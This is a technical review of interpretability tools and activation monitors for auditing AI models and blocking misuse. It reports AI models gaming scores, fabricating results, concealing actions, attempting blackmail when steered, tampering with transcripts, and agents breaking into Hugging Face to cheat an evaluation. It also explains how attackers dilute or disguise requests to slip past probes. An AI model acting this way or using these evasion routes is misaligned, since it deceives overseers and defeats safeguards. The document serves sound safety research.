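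A single description like this could be a hallucination, and there is no way to check it directly against what the model believed. The researchers instead tested whether the NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion more often when the model should have been more suspicious. They collected transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activations. A language model then graded each description for signs of evaluation awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's grades 97% of the time. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions showed awareness.

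The researchers first compared tests with real use. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. They also ran the NLA on 50 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Two sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% rate as a rough noise floor.

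Fifty sessions give only a rough estimate of such a floor. With two positives in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 14%. A rate of 6% on some evaluation could therefore be noise, while 26% is much harder to dismiss.

In the second comparison, the researchers steered the model. They took its activations on a prompt that described the situation as a test, subtracted its activations on a matched prompt, and used the difference as the steering direction. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the rate and steering away lowered it. This held even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of multiple-choice questions on which the model never wrote that it was in a test.

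Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real use. One GPQA question gave measurements from a chemical analysis and asked which of four compounds they matched. In the new version, the user had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of the four it was. The rate was the same or lower with the rewritten prompts on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

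All three results came out as predicted, which is good evidence that the NLA measures something related to evaluation awareness. But it may partly measure how much the input resembles a test. For example, the grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but a model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that it was being tested. The steering experiment largely avoids this problem because it doesn't change the prompts, but the NLA may simply have detected the direction that the researchers added.

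Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Counting a transcript as aware because of one description in 50 is also arbitrary, and this choice strongly affects the result. If the NLA and the grader together wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as aware by mistake. If they wrongly flagged one in 100, about 40% would be.

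The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in its response. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing. The statement took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. Even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of awareness. The rates are useful for comparing how realistic a model finds two evaluations, but they can't show that a model is unaware that it is being tested.

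A deceptive model might lie if auditors asked it afterwards whether it had suspected a test. An NLA's training rewards it for conveying what the activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it may report honestly even when the model would not. They acknowledge that other tools, such as linear probes, might do the same.

### Searching for a hidden motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model that is a well-known target for auditing games. They wanted it to have a hidden motive that would explain many small oddities in its behaviour, and they chose the motive to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

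Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The researchers then had teams with different levels of access try to discover the model's motive.

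Later that year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same job to AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents. If so, it might be of little help in finding a motive that a model infers from many documents but that none of them states outright.

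Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text unrelated to the target's motive. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the game. It could talk to the target in every run, and the researchers varied its other tools. The auditor won only if its final report showed that the target knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models. Identifying the habits alone was not enough.

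| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of runs, against under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More successes | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | No gain, because searching alone already worked well | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked for something like a recipe and got one with chocolate. It then ran the NLA across the reply and found descriptions of the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected this behavior with the others.

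The result with no training data matters most for real audits. Outside auditors rarely have a model's training data, and a developer who has all of it still needs to know what to search for. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those that could search only data from the first stage. They assumed the problem arose in later training and spent most of their searches there. The agents limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

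With a success rate of 12–15%, about six runs in seven still failed, but an auditor can run the agent more than once. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, compared with 26% for an agent that succeeds 3% of the time. The auditor would then need another method to work out which of the ten reports was correct.

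The game was also easier than a real audit because the researchers had earlier work to guide their choice of layer. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where that work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at the more usual depth, two thirds of the way through, mentioned individual biases but never the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

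It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activations. The verbalizer was never trained on the invented documents, but it began as a copy of the target, which had been trained on them. When a description named the Oxford study, the verbalizer may have been using knowledge from the target's training. This matters little if an auditor wants to know what a model learned in training, and an NLA for a production model would also start from a copy of that model. It matters more if the auditor wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

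### Three tests based on auditors' questions

Each attempt at the auditing game takes a long investigation and produces only a win or a loss. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published smaller tests that researchers can run on thousands of activations. They used the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, with a standard NLA trained on its layer 24.

The first test measures whether an NLA can bring out knowledge that a model has but can't or won't report. The researchers collected blog posts by authors of different ages, prose from 1700 to 1920, and English essays by speakers of nine native languages, and removed any document that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen to identify the author's age group, the period or the native language, once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations while reading that document. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost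 all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

So the activations held information about the authors that Qwen could not easily report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. An auditor who just wanted to know an author's native language would do better to give the document to a stronger model. The NLA is more useful for finding out what Qwen itself has inferred, which another model cannot determine by reading the document.

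The second test was whether the NLA's descriptions could help explain why a model got a question wrong. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers classed Qwen as misled if it chose the marked option but answered correctly once they removed the mark, and as wrong regardless if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A language model then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last black square and estimated the probability that the mark had misled Qwen. The test used 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

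An auditor faces a similar question when a model agrees with a user's false claim, because the model may share the user's mistake or may be agreeing to please them. On this test, the NLA improved early in training and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to it helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. In other experiments they cite, predictions of how a different prompt would change a model's behavior were no better when made by tools that read activations than when made from the transcript alone.

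The third test is for silent fabrication. The researchers wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as checking the status of a licence, and made each one impossible by breaking a tool or withholding information. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented the missing fact without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the information as false. Descriptions of honest transcripts were judged the same way only about 1% of the time. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers don't use this test to compare NLAs.

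An NLA can also get worse at an auditor's task while its training score is still improving. In the tests, all the scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLA became worse at identifying the period of a text and at describing how Qwen had solved a maths problem, even though its reconstructions continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing think that such information may do little to help rebuild an activation, so the NLA gradually replaces it with details that are more useful to the reconstructor.

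Reading more than one activation helped with some of these problems. The researchers built an NLA that received activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. After further training to reduce false claims, it outperformed the standard NLA on most of their tests, though not on the hints or the ages of bloggers. The extra layers particularly helped with some models trained to keep a word secret, because the word was easier to recover from early layers than from layer 24. An auditor using this kind of NLA would depend less on choosing the right layer.

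### A cheaper alternative: the Jacobian lens

An NLA needs two large models and a long training run. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced a much simpler tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

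It improves on the logit lens by first converting the activation into the format of the final layer. To find the right conversion, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation at layer l and token t would alter the final-layer activation at that token and at every later token t′. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t], for t′ ≥ t

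The result is one matrix per layer, whose entries give the average effect of each number in the middle-layer activation on each number in the final one. To read an activation hₗ, the researchers multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result, and apply the model's usual final matrix, W_U:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and an auditor reads the words at the top of the list. Averaging over many prompts favours concepts that the model is generally ready to output over words that happen to fit one sentence. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor readings. They call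 the results preliminary.

The J-lens produced suggestive readings in the audit of Opus 4.6. In one test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file where the score was stored. "Realistic" appeared in the lens's list of words as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false figures. In another session, the model failed to find a bug in a piece of software. "Panic" appeared when it decided to invent one, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception.

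Single words are easy to overinterpret, though. When Opus 4.6 silently corrected a faulty tool, "hiding" appeared at the start of the tool call, before the wrong result had come back, so it can't have reflected a plan to hide that result. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

A stronger experiment tested whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced a version of the blackmail scenario in which an executive planned to replace it. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of them. The researchers then removed from the model's activations the directions that the lens associates with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After this change, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

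Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the model's original good behaviour may have depended partly on knowing that it was in a test. Most of that behaviour did not depend on this knowledge, since the model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Auditors still have a practical reason to measure unspoken evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well when it knows it is being tested may behave badly in real use.

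The researchers also tried the lens on the target from the auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the target's replies, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden motive, and neither appeared in the logit lens's results for the target. But the researchers knew which two words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have to pick them out from more ordinary entries such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

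To test how closely the J-lens matches an NLA, the researchers had an auditing agent assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. Different versions of the agent used the J-lens, an NLA or an SAE. A language model then scored each answer out of ten for correctness and evidence. The J-lens agent did about as well as the NLA agent on four of the six transcripts. It did much worse on the transcript about rewarded even numbers, scoring 4.5 to the NLA agent's 10, because J-lens words such as "reward" and "rejection" were too vague to establish what Opus 4.6 suspected about its situation.

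The other large gap, 6.0 points against 9.9, came from the conversation about vodka. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before it reached that word. The J-lens agent found no words specific to Russian at those earlier tokens, so it answered that the claim was false. This counted as a mistake, but the researchers had taken the correct answers from the original NLA study, so the comparison was bound to favour the NLA. The lens may have missed the signal, since the agent could use it at only one layer. The champagne experiment gives the NLA some independent support because it shows that something other than "vodka" was enough to make the model reply in Russian, though it can't show how early in the prompt that happened.

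## The case for running internal monitors on all traffic

Activation explainers need too much computation to run on all of a popular model's traffic. A linear probe needs only about one multiplication for each number in an activation, and its score is ready while the target model is still running. People who want developers to monitor activations all the time begin their argument with this difference.

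They also argue that a monitor doesn't need open-ended descriptions, because a developer who wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons already knows what to look for. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put probes of this kind into user-facing versions of Gemini.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for cyberattacks, a developer labels attack requests 1 and other prompts 0, and saves the target model's activations from one layer as it reads them. For an activation h, the probe computes

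p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and the constant b shifts the total up or down to give the score. The sigmoid function σ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability. A score of zero gives a probability of one half.

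Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5. The dot product is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding b gives a score of 1, so p is about 0.73.

Training finds the weights. For an example with label y, the usual loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A probability of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 if the toy example was an attack and 1.31 if it was harmless. The developer adjusts w and b step by step to reduce the average loss over all the examples, without changing the target model.

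A linear probe can draw only a flat boundary between the two groups of activations, so it works best when the target model represents the property directly enough for a weighted sum of the activations to recover it. Some developers put a small neural network before the weighted sum, which allows curved boundaries and still takes very little compute.

### Combining the scores over a long text

A prompt has one label but may have thousands of activations, each with its own score. The monitor has to combine these scores into one, and how it does so can matter more than its weights.

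The simplest way to combine the token scores is to take their mean. Suppose ordinary tokens score −2 and a request for an attack contains 20 tokens that score 6 each. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined score is above zero. In a 40-token prompt, half of which is the request, the mean is 2 and the alarm goes off. If the user pastes the same request into 10,000 tokens of harmless code, the mean falls to −1.98 and p falls from 0.88 to 0.12, about the same as for a prompt with no attack in it.

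An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens should count most. It has a second list of weights, q, and takes a weighted average of the token scores v · hⱼ:

score = Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)(v · hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

This helps up to a point. Even if each token of the request gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, a million ordinary tokens will still outweigh the request.

Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, since one high-scoring token is enough to flag a prompt of any length. But longer prompts are also more likely to cause false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, while a million-token prompt is almost certain to cause one.

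As a compromise, the monitor can use a rolling mean, averaging the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest average. A real request raises the average by filling the window with high scores, while a single stray high score has little effect when averaged with nine low ones. An exponential moving average works similarly but needs to store only one number, updated at each token: sⱼ = αzⱼ + (1 − α)sⱼ₋₁, where zⱼ is the newest score. The monitor again keeps the highest value.

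With the scores from the example, the five methods give these results:

| Method | 40 tokens, half of them the attack | Same attack in 10,000 tokens | Same attack in 1,000,000 tokens | 1,000,000 harmless tokens, one stray score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.98 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Attention, 148 times the weight on high scores | 5.9 | −0.17 | −1.98 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
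| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest ten-token rolling mean | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

Only the rolling mean gets all four cases right. Real scores vary far more than these, so a developer has to measure each method's error rate.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues made those measurements for their cyberattack probes, which read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

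Cybersecurity is hard to monitor because legitimate work looks like an attack. "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" should trigger the probe, while a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 should not. The researchers call harmless prompts like the second "hard negatives" and had security experts collect and label them.

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including very long prompts made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository.

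Probes that averaged over the whole prompt failed almost completely on the long attacks:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
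| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The first two rows compare linear probes that the researchers trained the same way, by averaging over short prompts. The probes differed only in how they combined scores at run time. With the mean, the probe missed nearly every long attack, and with the moving average it caught nearly all of them. So the activations contained evidence of the attacks, but the mean diluted it. However, the moving average also raised false alarms on more than one in eight harmless long prompts, as the toy example would suggest.

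The researchers designed two new kinds of probe to deal with this. Both first pass each activation through a small network and use several "heads", each of which can learn to look for a different sign of an attack. A MultiMax probe takes the highest token score for each head and adds them up:

score = Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the network's output for token j and vₖ is the list of weights for head k. The rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The researchers chose it for further experiments because it had a low error rate and its results varied less between training runs than those of a close competitor.

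Using the maximum score across a prompt's tokens can easily cause false alarms on long prompts. The version of MultiMax in the table caught almost every long attack, but a version with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers had chosen its threshold using short prompts, which have far fewer tokens that could produce a stray high score.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and found a design about as good as the rolling attention probe. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

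The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since attacks are rare and developers don't want to obstruct other users. False alarms on hard negatives count less than missed attacks. By this measure, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and did better than the smaller Flash Lite, which scored 3.71%. Kramár and colleagues state that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but Flash and Pro have lower error rates than every probe in their own table. Elsewhere they use the word "comparable", which fits the results better.

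The probe also misses some kinds of attack more often than the average suggests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attack requests as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them, twice as many as Flash missed. In conversations that turned malicious over several turns, it missed 26%, against 14% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A probe like this can catch most people who ask plainly and many who use a standard trick, but a determined attacker can probably evade it.

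### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower one, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to the language model.

The best cascades had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. One that combined the probe with Flash beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash is the better classifier, but the probe makes different mistakes and is most reliable when its score is extreme. Sending those cases to Flash would replace some correct decisions with wrong ones. The researchers found that beyond a certain point, sending more cases to a language model raised the error rate.

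The size of this improvement is uncertain because the error bars for most settings overlap. The saving is much better established, since a developer pays 2% of Flash's price even if the cascade is only as accurate as Flash. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Pro model at every level of cost.

A language model can often interpret a request much better than a probe, which only computes a weighted sum of activations, and the figures for disguised attacks support this. This is a common argument against monitoring activations. But a developer with a fixed budget can run the language model either on a small sample of all traffic or on the cases where a probe's score is uncertain, and the second option is usually much better.

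### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Also in January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system screens for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An earlier version used language models to check inputs and outputs, which required 23% more computation, and it refused 0.38% of production traffic.

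The Gemini probes read only the prompt, while Anthropic's system also follows the reply as the model writes it. Seeing both matters because an answer can look harmless on its own but be dangerous given the question. Following the reply also makes training harder, because the label applies to a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token so that the system can stop a reply halfway.

Two exchanges can open with the same innocent discussion of chemistry, but only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. With an ordinary loss, the shared opening is labelled harmful in that exchange and harmless in the other, so training pushes the probe towards p = 0.5 on the opening, even though it is harmless in both.

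Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that an isolated spike would matter less. Second, they weighted the loss at each token t by how harmful the probe judged the text at that point, using the smoothed score z̄ₜ:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the loss given earlier for a single activation, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, the value the researchers used, a token with a score of 4 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −2. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score while barely increasing the loss, as long as it gives a high score once the instructions begin. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm dominates the loss. This penalty suits a monitor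 that runs during a reply, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

The probe read the activations from all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, about 1.4% of attacks got past it, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a classifier the researchers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. They estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it is less suited to making the final decision alone.

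A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores worked better than either score alone, and it let through fewer attacks than a pair of language-model classifiers did. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the second language model's scores were, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. The target model's activations therefore seem to provide some information that a separate model reading the text doesn't use. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used for testing, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

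The final system is a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides on the basis of both scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic ran it in the background on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three designs that use only language models:

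| Design | Computation, compared with the first row | Serious weaknesses found by attackers | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and output | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

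A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. In more than 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight against the system with the probe.

The reduction in compute is large and hard to dispute. The claim that this system is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on one successful attack in 198,000 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the rates of all the other designs. The researchers had also changed the target questions and the attackers' bounties between some of the tests. The evidence does support the claim that replacing the first language model with a probe cut the system's compute by a factor of about eight without making it noticeably easier to break. The system with the probe refused slightly more queries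 than the cascade without one, about one in 2,000 instead of one in 2,800.

### Monitoring agents as well as users

The Google and Anthropic probes look for dangerous requests from users. A company that runs AI agents also needs to know when the agents do things nobody authorised. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic for such actions in four automatic layers, numbered 0 to 3.

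Activation probes form layer 0, a model-based reviewer layer 1, an investigative agent layer 2, and an automated investigation layer 3. People then take over, with the aim of intervening before an incident escalates.

The order suits this kind of problem. "Unauthorised behaviour" is much harder to define in advance than "a request for help with a cyberattack", so the system needs more judgement after the first alarm. A probe's score can't show whether a user asked for an action, but a reviewer can consider the context, and an agent can then look for further evidence. These later layers investigate particular cases much as an auditor would, with the main difference that a monitor chose the cases.

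OpenAI previously used GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents. The monitor flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes, and caught every incident employees had reported and some they had missed. The most common problems were deception, concealing uncertainty and getting around restrictions. Each affected less than 1% of traffic, though even 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000. The monitor found no scheming or sabotage in real use.

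A language model can review a company's internal coding traffic without a probe screening it first, which weakens the cost argument for probes in this setting. Speed is a stronger argument, because an agent can do a great deal of damage in 30 minutes and a probe can score each token as the agent produces it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

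Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses that incident to argue for probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. Goodfire tested three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

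To look for an internal sign of this, the researchers used a method even simpler than training a probe. They took activations from simple, artificial examples of code and subtracted one average from another:

w = (average activation when cheating) − (average activation when not cheating)

The result is a direction, w, and the dot product of a new activation with w measures how far the activation points in that direction. To find out what the direction represented, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

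These passages share almost nothing with the artificial code except the idea of gaming a measure, so they are good evidence that the direction represents something like that idea. But the model wasn't cheating when it read about speed tests, so a monitor based on this direction alone might raise an alarm when a user asks about reward hacking, or when a model considers a shortcut and decides against it. The probes Goodfire then built may distinguish thinking about cheating from doing it, but a developer would want to test them on such cases.

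Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the chain of thought, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. If this holds up, it is the best argument for monitoring activations, because the probes would add protection that a text monitor can't, rather than just finding the same problems for less money. Goodfire points out that agents involved in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and that newer models seem better able to control what they write in their chain of thought.

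The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells interpretability software, including Silico, a product for language models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Anthropic has invested in the company, and OpenAI's leaders spoke to it several times while OpenAI was trying to understand its own security breaches.

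Reward hacking is so common on these benchmarks that a monitor can also easily look accurate. If 96% of attempts involve cheating, a monitor that flags every attempt will be right 96% of the time. On a model's everyday traffic, where cheating may be much rarer, a probe that looks accurate on the benchmarks could produce mostly false alarms.

Goodfire suggests running the probes during training, which is a more suitable use. A developer could pause a run when the model starts cheating, or find and fix broken or impossible tasks that reward cheating. A false alarm would waste some checking time but wouldn't interrupt a customer. Training the model on the probe scores would be riskier, because it could learn to cheat without being detected instead of learning not to cheat.

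### What a probe's score leaves out

The main objection to all of these systems is that a probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, and its score comes with no explanation. Someone who receives an alarm with a score of 0.93 knows that the activations resemble those of past attacks, but not which part of the request caused the alarm or whether the resemblance has anything to do with the danger.

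The first half of the objection is partly right. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed only 2.4% of attacks that used well-known jailbreaks, although it had not been trained on them, so a probe can recognise the kind of request it was trained to detect in some new forms. It did much worse when a language model had worked the request into a story. Nothing in its training would lead it to flag a different danger, such as a request for help with a biological weapon.

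A developer can train more probes to cover more dangers. The probes can all read the same activations, so each extra one adds little computation. But somebody has to think of each danger first and collect examples of it.

Supporters of internal monitors have a better answer to the second half. They say that a probe in a cascade doesn't have to justify anything, because it only chooses which exchanges get a closer look. Anthropic's probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe flagged. That many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that only triggers another check, though they would not be if the probe blocked exchanges itself.

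This answer doesn't apply to every cascade. In Google's design, a very high probe score is also final, so no later stage examines the inputs scored most likely to be attacks. A developer who wants a reason for every refusal would have to send those inputs to the language model too, which would take some extra compute.

A later stage cannot catch an attack that the probe misses. If the probe flags 95% of real attacks and the language model recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 95%. The developer can lower the probe's threshold to miss fewer attacks, but the language model must then check more traffic. Lowering the threshold works well if the probe gives most attacks at least a slightly raised score, but no reasonable threshold will catch a new kind of attack that scores no higher than ordinary traffic.

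A more awkward problem arises when the reviewer reads only text. A probe may detect that an agent is cheating when nothing the agent has written reveals it, and Goodfire's case for probes depends on such situations. The reviewer will find nothing wrong in the transcript and may dismiss the alarm, so the cascade would discard the cases in which the probe detected something the transcript didn't show.

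Anthropic's system avoids part of this problem by keeping the probe's score in the final decision, where it has slightly more weight than the language model's. A very high probe score can then lead to a refusal even if the language model rates the text as only mildly suspicious. That is reasonable for blocking a single reply, since the user can ask again. It would be harder to justify shutting down an agent in the middle of important work, or accusing a customer of planning an attack, because of the same alarm. People making those decisions need evidence they can examine, and a later layer has to look for it in the agent's actions, the files it changed, or a rerun of the same task.

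## The case for relying first on transcripts and behaviour

Some researchers think developers should first have a capable language model read what the target model wrote and did, then rerun the task with a changed prompt if something looks odd. They accept that activations contain information, but they want to know how much an interpretability tool adds for someone who already has the transcript. If a probe raises an alarm that nothing in the transcript supports, the developer has to decide whether to believe it.

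The measure they use is uplift:

uplift = score with the transcript and the tool − score with the transcript alone

A tool can produce striking descriptions and still provide no uplift, because the reader could have reached the same answer without it. Uplift also depends on the reader. In tests by Bazzani and Mossing, an NLA helped Qwen3-8B identify writers' native languages, but it would have helped a stronger reader such as Claude Opus 4.8 much less.

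### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured the uplift from activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs on ordinary behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. The researchers had no obvious reason to want a negative result, since Karvonen led the original work on activation oracles and the other three helped develop NLAs.

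In one of their cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the program alone, Gemma made it in 1 of 30 responses.

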